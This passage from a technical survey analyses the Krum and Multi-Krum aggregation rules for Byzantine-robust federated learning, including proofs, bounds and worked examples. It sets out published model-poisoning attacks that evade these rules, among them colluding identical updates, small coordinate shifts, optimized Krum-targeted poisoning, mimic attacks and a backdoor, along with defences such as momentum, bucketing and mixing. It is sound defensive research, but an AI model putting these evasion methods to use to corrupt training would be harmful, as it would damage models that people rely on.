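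The combined bound also shows how the two rules differ when attackers are rare. For a small share of Byzantine workers, Multi-Krum's κ* is between about 4 and 6 times f/n, so it shrinks with the number of attackers. Krum's κ* stays near 1 or above however few attackers there are, because a single honest update is some distance from the honest average. Allouah and colleagues call Krum suboptimal because the lowest coefficient any rule can have is of order f/n.

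These results do not show which m is best. In the three-group example, a server that averages m = 80 updates selects only zeros, and the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.125. But the upper bounds are lowest at m = 90.

### How far the 2026 proof is the first

The diameter bound from 2022 already implies that Multi-Krum's κ* is finite. If two honest updates lie at distances a and b from h, the squared distance between them is at most 2(a² + b²), and a² + b² is at most (n − f)·v. So D² ≤ 2(n − f)·v, and therefore

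κ* ≤ 2(n − f)·λ².

This holds for every m up to n − f and for the same scores that Bareilles and colleagues use. Farhadkhani and colleagues had therefore proved Multi-Krum robust by their own definition four years earlier, though they did not state the result in terms of variance. The 2026 paper does not cite their work, and it cites *AGGREGATHOR* only as one of the papers that suggest practitioners prefer Multi-Krum.

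For m = n − f, the two papers give these upper bounds on κ*:

| n | f | Implied by the 2022 bound | 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.08 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.36 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.4 | 2.62 |
| 20 | 6 | 27.7 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 139 | 7.8 |

With 100 workers, the older result gives the smaller bound when at most four are Byzantine. That bound becomes much larger as the number of Byzantine workers rises, and when their share is fixed, it grows in proportion to n, the total number of workers. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first bound on Multi-Krum's κ* that depends only on the share of Byzantine workers, so it is the same for 20 workers with f = 6 as for 100 with f = 30.

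Both proofs also cover the original scores, with f + 1 in place of f. They then allow m up to n − f − 1, which is 13 for 20 workers and f = 6. This range includes every m that the 2019 theorem covers.

### A smaller constant for the 2017 guarantee

The bounds on κ* hold for arbitrary vectors. Comparing them with the 2017 guarantee requires assuming again that honest updates are independent, with mean g and expected squared noise dσ².

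The honest average h is the mean of a fixed group of workers, and the attackers have no influence on who belongs to it. So h has mean g, which avoids the gap in the 2017 proof. The expected variance of the honest updates around h is slightly less than dσ². Hence

‖E F − g‖² = ‖E(F − h)‖² ≤ E‖F − h‖² ≤ κ*·dσ².

The expected output lies within √κ*·√d·σ of the true gradient, so √κ* can replace η. The moment condition also holds, because the length of F is at most ‖h‖ + √(κ*·v), and both terms are at most a constant times the sum of the honest updates' lengths.

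For Krum, the 2026 upper bound on κ* gives the following factors. The last column uses f + 1 instead of f, to match the definition Blanchard and colleagues used when they proved η.

| Workers n | f | η (2017) | √κ* at most, newer definition | √κ* at most, 2017 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 6 | 14.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 8 | 28.4 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 30 | 59.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
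| 100 | 48 | 346 | 8.7 | 12.2 |

Unlike η, the new factor does not keep growing as workers join if the share of attackers stays the same. The new bound also settles the two cases that the repair of the 2017 proof left open, where one of five or one of six workers is Byzantine. The new factor is 4.18 for five workers and 3.41 for six, below the η values of 4.24 and 4.12, so Krum satisfies Proposition 1 of Blanchard and colleagues in these cases too.

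The required mini-batch is also smaller. With 20 workers, f = 6 and single-example gradients whose error is the same length as the true gradient, 11 examples per worker are enough for the newer definition of Krum, instead of more than 208. To guarantee an angle of 30°, each worker needs 41 examples instead of 832.

The region where training may stall also shrinks. For Krum with 20 workers and f = 6, the 2026 bound on κ*, together with the small distance between h and g, reduces the long-run gradient in the *Phocas* theorem from about 21 times the noise to about 3.5 times. For Multi-Krum with m = 14, the combined bound gives 2.7 times the noise.

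These factors are still above 1, so large models remain a problem. In the example with a million parameters, the guarantee for Krum now requires a mini-batch about 1,020 times larger, down from 20,800 times.

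## Attacks that stay within the spread of honest updates

The guarantees for Krum and Multi-Krum all allow an error proportional to the gradient noise. The attackers in the 2017 experiments sent huge vectors that Krum could easily reject, so they did not exploit this allowance. When later researchers tested attackers who stayed close to the honest updates, Krum did much worse.

A Byzantine update placed among the honest ones has close neighbours. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) points out that attackers can also lower their scores by all sending the same vector, which gives each of them f − 1 neighbours at distance zero. Honest updates hardly ever get this advantage because they are almost never identical.

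### An example with nine workers

Nine workers train a model with one parameter, and the server has set f = 3. The six honest workers send −0.4, 0.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, which average 0.43. The three attackers all send −0.2. Krum scores each update by its distances to its 9 − 3 − 2 = 4 nearest neighbours.

| Update | Its four neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (each of the three) | −0.2, −0.2, −0.4, 0.0 | **0.08** |
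| 0.0 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.2 | 0.16 |
| −0.4 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.0 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.0, 0.5, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.0, −0.2 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.5, 1.4, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.71 |
| 1.4 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.0 | 4.46 |

Krum returns −0.2, a step in the wrong direction. If the attackers had sent −100, it would have returned 0.2. The attack works because all three attackers sent the same value. If only one had sent −0.2 and the other two had sent something far away, −0.2 would have scored 0.73, and Krum would have chosen the honest 0.0, with its lower score of 0.49.

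The attack can succeed even when Krum chooses an honest update. If all three attackers send −0.5, the honest update −0.4 has three neighbours at a distance of 0.1. Krum chooses it because its score of 0.19 is the lowest, and the server takes a wrong step.

Multi-Krum also moves in the wrong direction in the original example, as does minimum diameter averaging, which averages the tightest group of n − f updates.

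| Rule | Output when the attackers send −0.2 |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.22 |
| Median | 0.00 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 6 | −0.13 |
| Minimum diameter averaging | −0.13 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 4 | −0.15 |
| Krum | −0.20 |

The server cannot determine from these nine numbers that a negative step is wrong, because the Byzantine workers might instead be the three that sent 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. The honest average would then be −0.13, which is what Multi-Krum with m = 6 returns.

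None of this contradicts the 2017 theorem, which applies only if the true gradient is more than η times as long as the noise. For n = 9 and f = 3, η is 11.2. Estimated from the six honest values, the noise is about 0.65, so the gradient would have to be longer than about 7.3, but the honest values average only 0.43.

The 2026 bound holds in this example, but it is too loose to rule out selecting an update with the wrong sign. Under the newer definition of Krum, with five neighbours, Krum still selects −0.2, which has the lower score, 0.24 against 0.32. The squared distance of −0.2 from the honest average is 1.15 times the variance of the honest updates, and the bound allows up to 11.7 times.

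### Reversing the gradient

In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) studied an attack they called inner product manipulation. The attackers try to give the server's output a negative inner product with the true gradient, so that small steps raise the loss. Against Krum, all attackers send −ε·h, where h is the honest average and ε is a small positive number. Near a minimum, h is short but the honest updates are still noisy, so −ε·h may be no farther from them than they are from one another.

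Their theorem concerns the largest number of attackers that Krum permits, n = 2f + 3. It has three conditions:

- Every honest update lies within a distance of ‖h‖ from h.
- Any two honest updates are at least ε‖h‖ apart.
- The number of honest workers, n − f, is greater than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

Under these conditions Krum returns −εh, so its expected output points against the true gradient.

The proof compares the scores of Byzantine and honest updates. Each update has n − f − 2 = f + 1 neighbours. For a Byzantine update, f − 1 of these are copies at distance zero, and the other two are honest. The first condition puts every honest update within (2 + ε)‖h‖ of the Byzantine update −εh, so the Byzantine score is at most 2(2 + ε)²‖h‖². All of an honest update's neighbours, honest or Byzantine, are at least ε‖h‖ away, so its score is at least (n − f − 2)·ε²‖h‖². As the number of workers grows,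 this lower bound rises while the upper bound on the Byzantine score stays the same. The third condition gives the number of workers at which every honest score exceeds the Byzantine one.

With ε = 1, the theorem requires more than 20 honest workers, and therefore at least 39 in total. With ε = 0.5, it requires at least 103 in total. Its conditions cannot all hold for a model with only one or two parameters, because so many updates this far apart do not fit within a distance of ‖h‖ from h, but models in practical use have far more parameters. Xie and colleagues concede that the first condition does not always hold, since it fails whenever the noise in an honest update is longer than the honest average.

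The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the paper illustrates with nine workers and one parameter. Six honest workers send values between 0 and 0.5, and three attackers send −0.1. Krum returns −0.1, although no honest worker sent a negative number.

The paper also claims that the attack works even where the assumptions of the earlier theorems hold. This cannot be true of Krum, because the definition of (α, f)-Byzantine resilience already requires a positive inner product, and Krum satisfies that definition whenever the gradient is longer than η times the noise. The paper later gives a better explanation of the failure, which is that the 2017 condition does not hold near a minimum if the noise persists there.

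In the experiment, 25 workers trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with mini-batches of 50. Partway through training, attackers replaced 11 workers, the most that Krum allows. Krum failed when ε was small and even when it was 1, but withstood the attack when ε was 10. The theorem requires more than 14 honest workers for any ε up to 1, so attackers can succeed well outside its conditions. The result also explains why Krum withstood the much longer reversed gradients in the 2017 test.

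### Small shifts in every coordinate

When a model has many parameters, an attacker can change an update more and still stay within the spread of honest updates. Honest updates differ a little in every coordinate, and over a million coordinates these differences add up to a large distance.

Suppose the noise in honest updates is independent in each of the d coordinates, with standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ². A vector that differs from the true gradient by σ in every coordinate is also at a squared distance of about 2dσ² from an honest update, with dσ² from the shift and dσ² from the noise. By the distances Krum uses, this vector is therefore about as far from the honest updates as they are from one another. But an attacker can choose the direction of the shift in every coordinate to do harm, whereas honest noise is random.

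The copies then lead Krum to select a Byzantine update. With 51 workers, ten of them Byzantine, Krum scores each update against its 39 nearest neighbours and picks the lowest score. An honest update scores about 39 × 2dσ² = 78dσ². A Byzantine update has nine copies at zero distance and 30 honest neighbours, so it scores only about 60dσ².

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) tested shifts of this kind in *A Little Is Enough*. Their attackers do not see the honest updates, so they estimate the mean and spread in each coordinate from their own workers' data. This works if all workers draw from the same distribution. These attackers therefore need much less knowledge than Blanchard and colleagues allowed attackers to have.

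On CIFAR-10, a network with about a million parameters reached an accuracy of 59.6% without attackers. With 20% of the workers corrupt and a shift of one standard deviation, it lost the following shares of that accuracy:

| Rule | Accuracy lost | Accuracy left, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The losses must be relative, because the model had less than 66 percentage points of accuracy to lose. Krum's remaining accuracy is close to the 20.9% that Baruch and colleagues measured when they shifted the parameters of every worker, as one would expect if Krum picked an attacker's vector in nearly every round. Krum lost 33% even when 5% of the workers were corrupt.

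Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. If a fifth of the workers shift their updates by σ, the average moves by only 0.2σ. The paper did not test Multi-Krum, but the same arithmetic applies. If m = n − f = 41 and the selection includes all ten Byzantine updates, the output moves by (10/41)σ ≈ 0.24σ, only slightly more than the plain average. With m = 10, all ten selected updates could be Byzantine, and the output would move by the full σ, as with Krum. A server that expects this attack therefore has a strong reason to choose a large m.

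Krum also came last on the MNIST digits, where 12 of 51 workers shifted their parameters by 1.5 standard deviations. The calculation with independent noise predicts that Krum would reject this shift, since the Byzantine updates would score 84.5dσ² and the honest ones 74dσ². So that calculation underestimates how far attackers can shift their updates without being rejected. Attackers can also put all of their deviation into a single coordinate, and El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that the distance they can move it grows in proportion to √d.

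Attackers can also plant a backdoor while staying within the spread of honest updates. The backdoor makes the model give a label the attackers chose to any image that contains a certain pattern. With 24% of the workers corrupt, the MNIST model trained with Krum classified 95.2% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 96.1% without an attack, a drop that an operator would hardly notice. But it gave the attackers' label to every test image with the pattern, and the CIFAR-10 model did so in 95.1% of cases. With plain averaging, the attack succeeded in 36.9% of cases on MNIST and 7.3% on CIFAR-10, though a stronger version also worked against averaging on MNIST.

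According to the paper's NeurIPS 2019 meta-review, some of the attacked methods may still be robust in their original setting. This is true of Krum in that its theorem still holds, but large models rarely meet the theorem's noise condition at ordinary batch sizes.

### An attack designed for Krum

Attackers can do more damage if they know which rule the server uses. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) treats the attack on Krum as an optimization problem. In each round, the attacker tries to move the model as far as possible against its current direction of progress while ensuring that Krum still selects the malicious update. The other compromised workers send vectors close to that update. In the main tests, 20 of 100 workers were compromised, and Krum scored each update by its distance to its 78 nearest neighbours. The other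 compromised workers supplied 19 of the malicious update's neighbours, so it needed to be close to only 59 honest updates. The vectors they sent were not identical, so a server could not stop the attack by discarding exact duplicates.

The table gives error rates when the attackers knew only the data and updates of the workers they controlled. Against each rule, they used the attack designed for that rule.

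| Task | Krum, no attack | Krum, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked | Coordinate-wise median, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 14% | 72% | 23% | 19% |
| Digits, neural network | 11% | 75% | 14% | 28% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16% | 90% | 26% | 21% |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | 29% | 73% | 69% | 57% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 3% | 17% | 14% | 17% |

A 90% error rate on Fashion-MNIST is no better than guessing among its ten classes. When the attackers could see every worker's data and updates, Krum's error rates rose by at most another eight percentage points. Random Gaussian updates had almost no effect on Krum in any of these tasks, which agrees with the 2017 spam experiment. Fang and colleagues suggest that Krum did worst because it uses a single worker's update, while the other two rules combine values from several workers.

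The honest workers in these tests held different mixes of classes, which spreads their updates farther apart. The attack did not depend on this. In a separate test, the researchers distributed 6,000 digits among the 100 workers at random, and the attack still raised Krum's error from 23% to 85%.

The attackers had to know the aggregation rule. The attack designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15% and the median's from 13% to 18%, and the attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. Fang and colleagues note that a service might publish its rule to earn users' trust, so an operator should not count on secrecy.

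An operator would not easily notice the attack from the training curve, because the training error kept falling throughout, with no sudden rise to prompt a return to an earlier model. Keeping the best intermediate model instead of the last one reduced the neural network's error on the digits only from 75% to 69%, even though the researchers used the test data to choose it. They also tried a filter in which the server, before running Krum, removed the updates that most increased the error or the loss on 100 labelled examples it held. With logistic regression on the digits, the strongest version of this filter lowered the error from 72% to 48%, still more than three times the error without attackers.

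### A wrong value in every update

All these attacks keep within the limit of f Byzantine workers. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie and colleagues considered faults that can exceed this limit. They allowed up to f wrong values in each coordinate, which may come from different workers in different coordinates. Transmission errors could produce this pattern, as could an attacker with access to one of several servers that each hold part of the parameters.

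The paper proves that every rule that returns one of its inputs fails in this setting. Suppose five workers train a model with five parameters, and all compute the true gradient (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). A fault then changes worker 1's first value to −100, worker 2's second value to −100, and so on. Only one of the five values for each parameter is wrong, but every update contains a wrong value. Each update's inner product with the true gradient is 4 − 100 = −96, so the server steps the wrong way whichever update it picks.

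The theorem does not cover Multi-Krum, which returns an average, but Multi-Krum also fails on this example because any average of updates with an inner product of −96 has the same inner product. The coordinate-wise median returns (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), since four of the five values in each coordinate are correct. Under the 2017 definition, all five workers are Byzantine, so Krum's guarantee does not cover the example.

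If all d coordinates of the gradient are equally large, a single wrong value must be more than d − 1 times the normal size to reverse the update. In a large model, a simple check on the range of values would catch an error that big. Several smaller errors in each update could together reverse it too.

Xie and colleagues tested this kind of fault with 20 workers and the MNIST digits. For each of the first 1,000 coordinates, they flipped bits in one of the 20 workers' values. Krum and Multi-Krum (in its repeated version) got stuck at poor models for every permitted setting of f. In a second experiment, 20 servers each held a share of the parameters, and an attacker at one server multiplied each arriving value by −10²⁰ with a probability of 0.05%. Training still worked only with the coordinate-wise median and a related rule that averages the values nearest the median.

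### Workers that average over rounds

Krum does badly against nearby attacks because honest updates are spread widely enough for the attackers to hide among them. Larger mini-batches reduce the spread, but each worker then has to compute more in every round. Workers can instead send momentum, which averages their own gradients over many rounds:

uₜ = β·uₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·Vₜ

Here Vₜ is the worker's new gradient estimate, uₜ is the vector it sends, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly old gradients fade.

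If the parameters hardly move, the noise in different rounds is independent and partly cancels. The gradient from k rounds ago has a weight of (1 − β)βᵏ, and the squares of these weights add up to

(1 − β)² / (1 − β²) = (1 − β)/(1 + β).

Momentum reduces the variance of the noise by a factor of 19 when β = 0.9 and by a factor of 199 when β = 0.99. Without momentum, the larger reduction would require a mini-batch 199 times as large.

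In the nine-worker example, β = 0.99 would pull the honest values about 14 times closer to their average of 0.43. To keep the same position relative to the honest values, the attackers would have to send 0.39 instead of −0.2. Krum would still select this value, but the step would be close to the honest average.

The workers have to do this averaging themselves, before the server selects updates. If the server instead averaged Krum's outputs over time, the updates would be just as spread out when Krum compared them, and a bias that attackers introduced in every round would remain in the average.

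A drawback of momentum is that the average lags behind the current gradient, because it includes older gradients from earlier parameters. A larger β reduces the noise but increases the lag. Small steps limit the lag because the parameters then change slowly.

In 2021, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault found in experiments that worker momentum helped several rules against the attacks of Xie and colleagues and of Baruch and colleagues. A year later, Farhadkhani and colleagues gave a general proof for any rule with a finite λ in their diameter bound, which includes their versions of Krum and Multi-Krum for every f below n/2. They assume that the gradient changes gradually as the parameters move and that the noise has bounded variance. They do not assume, as the 2017 theorem does, that the gradient is large compared with the noise, which is the assumption that attackers exploit.

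With suitable choices of β and the step size, the expected squared length of the gradient, at a round picked at random from T rounds, is at most of order

√( (dσ²/T) · ( 1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f) ) ).

This goes to zero as T grows, even if the noise never disappears. Earlier results for persistent noise guaranteed only that training would reach a region that did not shrink with more rounds. Here, longer training uses smaller steps and a β closer to 1, so the workers average over more rounds and the honest updates get closer to one another.

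The number of rounds needed to reach a given bound is roughly proportional to λ²(n − f). With 20 workers and f = 6, λ is 2.32 for Krum and 1.00 for Multi-Krum with m = 14, so Multi-Krum needs less than a fifth as many rounds. Krum's bound also gets worse as honest workers join, whereas the bound for ordinary averaging without attackers improves.

The constants are too large for the theorem to guarantee much in a run of practical length. Suppose there are 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, the noise has length 1, the gradient changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the loss starts 2.3 above its minimum, which is about the loss from guessing among ten classes. After 2,500 rounds with Krum, the theorem limits the expected squared gradient to about 137. But under these assumptions the squared gradient cannot exceed 4.6 even at the start, and the bound falls below 4.6 only after more than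 two million rounds.

In experiments, momentum worked far sooner than the theorem guarantees. Farhadkhani and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 rounds with 25 workers and on MNIST for 800 rounds with 15 workers. In the results they highlight, five workers were Byzantine and used one of four attacks: the shift from *A Little Is Enough*, the reversed gradient from *Fall of Empires*, a plain sign reversal or false labels. Without momentum, some attacks badly damaged training even under rules that meet the paper's condition. With momentum at β = 0.99, Krum and the other rules that meet the condition reached about the same accuracy under all four attacks as averaging did without attackers.

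Momentum also needed a suitable rule. Comparative gradient elimination, which filters updates by their length and does not meet the condition, did as badly on CIFAR-10 with β = 0.99 as without momentum. The CIFAR-10 runs also used a step size of 0.25, far larger than the roughly 0.0001 the theorem prescribes under the assumptions above, so the good accuracies are evidence only about these four attacks, not about every attack the theorem covers.

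Averaging over rounds removes only random noise, so if honest workers hold different data, their running averages settle at different values. Farhadkhani and colleagues leave that case to future work.

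## Clients whose data differ

When honest clients hold different data, their updates differ even with momentum or larger mini-batches. Krum may then exclude some honest clients in every round, even if nobody is attacking.

### Ten honest clients

Suppose ten honest clients train a model with one parameter. The server does not know that all of them are honest and has set f = 2, so each score uses 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 neighbours. Seven clients send 0. The other three hold different data and send 1.

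The six nearest neighbours of each 0 are all zeros, so it scores 0. Each 1 has the two other ones and four zeros as its nearest neighbours, so it scores 4. Krum returns 0, while the honest average is 0.3. Multi-Krum with m = 8 averages the seven zeros and one 1, which gives 0.125.

The error does not cancel over time. Suppose each client's loss is half the squared distance between the parameter x and the value that best fits its data, which is 0 for the seven clients and 1 for the three. Their gradients are x and x − 1, so the two groups' updates always differ by 1 and the scores stay at 0 and 4. Krum applies the majority's gradient in every round, so x settles at 0. It settles at 0.125 with Multi-Krum and at 0.3 with plain averaging. A minority client's loss is then 0.5 under Krum and 0.245 under averaging.

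Changing f does not make Krum choose a minority update. With f = 0, each update has eight neighbours, the scores are 2 and 6, and Krum still returns 0. With f = 3 and m = n − f = 7, Multi-Krum also returns 0. An operator who sets f high to guard against attackers may therefore exclude a whole group of honest clients.

In federated learning the server usually draws a random set of clients each round, and a minority of the population is sometimes a majority of the clients drawn. Suppose 30% of a large population would send 1, the rest would send 0, and the server draws ten clients per round with f = 2. Krum returns 1 when at least six of the ten send 1, and in half of the five-to-five ties. This happens in about 10% of rounds, so the minority's influence is about a third of its share of the population. If the minority makes up 10% of the population, Krum returns 1 in about one round in 1,100.

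The excluded clients could be people who write in a less common dialect, or hospitals that treat a rare disease. If they hold most of the examples of some class, the model may never learn that class. Krum cannot account for this, because it uses only distances, and rare data produces distant updates. The same effect underlies the two-cluster example from which Bareilles and colleagues derived their lower bound on Krum's κ*.

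Larger mini-batches do not help. Write gᵢ for the gradient on all of client i's data, and let the noise in each update be independent with an expected squared length of dσ². The expected squared distance between two honest updates is then

‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² + 2dσ².

A larger batch shrinks only the second term. In the ten-client example that term is already zero, as if every client had used an infinitely large batch. Less noise can even make Krum exclude the minority more often. When the noise is much larger than the difference between the groups, Krum picks each of the ten clients about equally often. As the noise falls, it picks a client from the majority in more and more of the rounds.

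### Krum on sorted digits

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested several aggregation rules on the MNIST digits with 24 workers and no attackers. They made each digit about half as common as the one before, so the most common digit had 500 times as many images as the rarest. Then they sorted the images by digit and gave each worker an equal slice, so about half the workers saw only the most common digit.

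Krum reached an accuracy of 89.9%, compared with 98.75% for plain averaging and 97.95% for Krum on identically distributed data. The eight-point drop understates the damage because the test images had the same imbalance, with the three most common digits making up about 88% of them. Karimireddy and colleagues attribute accuracies below 90% here to learning the top two or three classes and ignoring the rest.

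When clients' data differ, no single client represents the whole data set. A rule that selects one update must therefore avoid attackers and also, over time, select every honest client about equally often.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness with what Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack, in which every attacker copies the same honest client's update. Suppose four honest clients send 0, four send 1, and two attackers copy a client that sends 0. The server then receives six zeros and four ones. With six neighbours, each 0 scores 1 and each 1 scores 3, so Krum returns 0 in every round, although the honest average is 0.5. The server cannot filter out the copies, because an honest client sent the same vector.

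The attackers choose a target by watching the honest updates for about one pass through the data. They find the direction in which these updates vary most and copy a worker whose update lies far out in that direction. Krum's accuracy was 37.3% with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and equally common digits sorted by label. Plain averaging reached 92.7%, since five extra copies of one update change an average of 25 only moderately. Under the same attack on identically distributed data, Krum's accuracy was 90.4%.

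### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a step that the server carries out before it applies Krum or another rule.

1. Put the n updates in random order.
2. Divide them into groups, or buckets, of s updates each. The last bucket may be smaller.
3. Average the updates in each bucket.
4. Apply Krum to the averages.

The server reshuffles the updates into buckets every round. In the ten-client example, buckets of two give five averages, which is enough for Krum with f = 1 and two neighbours per average. With probability 2/3, the three updates equal to 1 land in different buckets. The averages are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and Krum returns 0.5. Otherwise, two of them share a bucket, the averages are 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and Krum returns 0. The expected output is 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.33, close to the honest average of 0.3. Without buckets, Krum with f = 1 always returns 0.

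Bucketing makes the inputs more alike, since averaging honest updates in buckets of s divides the expected squared distance between two bucket averages by s. But one Byzantine update contaminates its whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can grow by a factor of s. With buckets of two, tolerating two attackers under the 2017 condition requires seven buckets, and so at least 13 clients instead of seven.

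Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, if the bucket size suits the share of attackers, the expected squared error of Krum with bucketing is at most proportional to that share times the expected squared distance between honest updates. The error therefore shrinks as attackers become rarer, which is not true of Krum without bucketing. The proof requires that fewer than a quarter of the buckets contain an attacker's update. A different argument would allow a higher limit, but its bound would grow with the number of buckets, because Krum chooses a bucket based on the data and may choose an unusually distant one.

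The table gives accuracies on the sorted digits, without bucketing and with buckets of two. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping averages all updates after limiting how far each can lie from a reference point.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
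| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The runs with the mimic attack had 600 steps instead of 4,500 and used data in which every digit was equally common, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable. Within each half, Krum did better with bucketing than without it, but it came last when every rule used bucketing. An average of two workers' updates covers at most a few digits, and Krum still uses only one such average per round. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centred clipping for practical use, although the right clipping limit depends on how much honest updates differ.

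In one run with 20 workers, two were Byzantine and trained on false labels. Without buckets, Krum chose one of these two almost every time, probably because they had images of all ten digits, while each honest worker had images of only one or two digits. An update computed from all the digits, even with wrong labels, can lie closer to the middle of the updates than any honest one. With buckets of two or three, Krum's choices were spread more evenly across the workers.

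### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing relies on a random shuffle, which can by bad luck put every attacker in a different bucket. Allouah and colleagues object that this randomness remains even when every worker computes its exact gradient. They instead propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which has no random step.

1. For each update, find the n − f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself.
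2. Replace the update with the average of these n − f.
3. Apply Krum to the n new vectors.

In the ten-client example with f = 2, each 0 becomes the average of seven zeros and a single 1, which is 0.125, and each 1 becomes the average of three ones and five zeros, which is 0.375. The gap between the groups shrinks from 1 to 0.25. Krum then returns 0.125, the same as Multi-Krum with m = 8, which still underrepresents the minority in every round. With f = 1, Krum returns 0.22 after mixing, and with f = 0 every vector becomes 0.3.

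Bucketing and mixing therefore make different errors. With f = 1, bucketing gives 0 or 0.5 in any one round and 0.33 on average, so its squared error averages about 0.057. Mixing gives 0.22 every time, with a squared error of 0.006, but it underweights the minority in every round.

The gap shrinks because any two lists of n − f updates have at least n − 2f members in common. Two mixed vectors can differ only through the remaining f members of each list. Allouah and colleagues turn this into a bound. If a rule is (f, κ)-robust, the same rule with mixing is (f, κ′)-robust with

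κ′ ≤ 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

For the version of Krum in "Fixing by Mixing", with 100 workers of which one is Byzantine (f = 1), nearest-neighbor mixing lowers the bound on the robustness coefficient from 6.06 to 0.57. If f is a small share of the n workers, the coefficient after mixing has the optimal order, f/n.

The constants are large, however, so with 100 workers mixing lowers the bound only up to f = 9. In the main experiment, which had 17 workers and f = 4, mixing raises the bound from 8.7 to 23.8, so the theory does not explain the improvement that Allouah and colleagues measured there.

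The coefficient determines how far training can get. Let G² be an upper limit on the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. If clients compute exact gradients, Allouah and colleagues prove that after T rounds the squared gradient at the model their algorithm returns is at most

4κG² + 4L·(Q(x₀) − Q*)/T,

where Q is now the honest clients' average cost and L limits how fast its gradient changes. The second term vanishes with more rounds, but the first remains. With mixing, it is of order (f/n)·G², so it shrinks as attackers become rarer. The paper has a similar result, in expectation, for mini-batches with worker momentum.

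In the experiment, 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, trained a convolutional network on MNIST with momentum of 0.9. The workers' shares of each digit were drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, which gives most workers only a few of the ten digits. The figures are the highest accuracies during 800 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Krum | Bucketing, then Krum | Mixing, then Krum |
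|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts (*A Little Is Enough*) | 10.2% | 44.8% | 78.3% |
| Reversed average (*Fall of Empires*) | 10.3% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| False labels | 12.8% | 56.2% | 93.1% |
| Sign reversal | 51.2% | 47.5% | 82.4% |
| Mimic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 97.7% |

Averaging without attackers reached 98.0%. Krum alone did no better than guessing under two attacks. Mixing gave the best result in every row, but two of its five accuracies are still below 80%. Reporting the highest accuracy also makes all three methods look better than they would in use, because an operator without test data would not know at which step to stop. Bucketing had little room to help here because pairing 17 updates gives only nine buckets. Four attackers can contaminate four of them, and Krum's 2017 condition then requires at least eleven buckets.

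Other rules gained from mixing too. Their worst results across the five attacks ranged from 75% to 79%, compared with 70% for Krum. On CIFAR-10, with two Byzantine workers among 17 and milder differences in data, Krum with bucketing was less accurate under small shifts than any rule with mixing, and its results varied much more from run to run.

### Comparing layers and directions

Bucketing and mixing change the vectors before Krum compares them. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) instead change the comparison in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, because a network's layers can differ greatly in size. In one of their networks, the first convolutional layer has about 600 parameters and the first dense layer has 1.6 million. The dense layer therefore dominates the distances and largely determines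 which update Krum selects.

One method applies Krum to each layer separately and joins the selected layers, which may come from different clients. It also replaces the usual distance with the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between two vectors. Cosine distance ignores length, so an attacker could send an enormous vector in a common direction. The server therefore first shortens every vector longer than the median length. An earlier paper, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (2023), also split gradients into low-dimensional pieces to cope with differing data.

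García-Márquez and colleagues tested the method on data that differed naturally between clients. In one task, each client held photographs of one celebrity, and the model had to recognize whether the person was smiling. In another, each client held digits written by one person. The table gives accuracies without attackers, averaged over the last ten rounds.

| Version of Krum | Smiles, one celebrity per client | Digits, one writer per client |
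|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4% | 89.9% |
| Layer by layer | 71.2% | 92.3% |
| Cosine distance | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Both | 88.5% | 93.5% |

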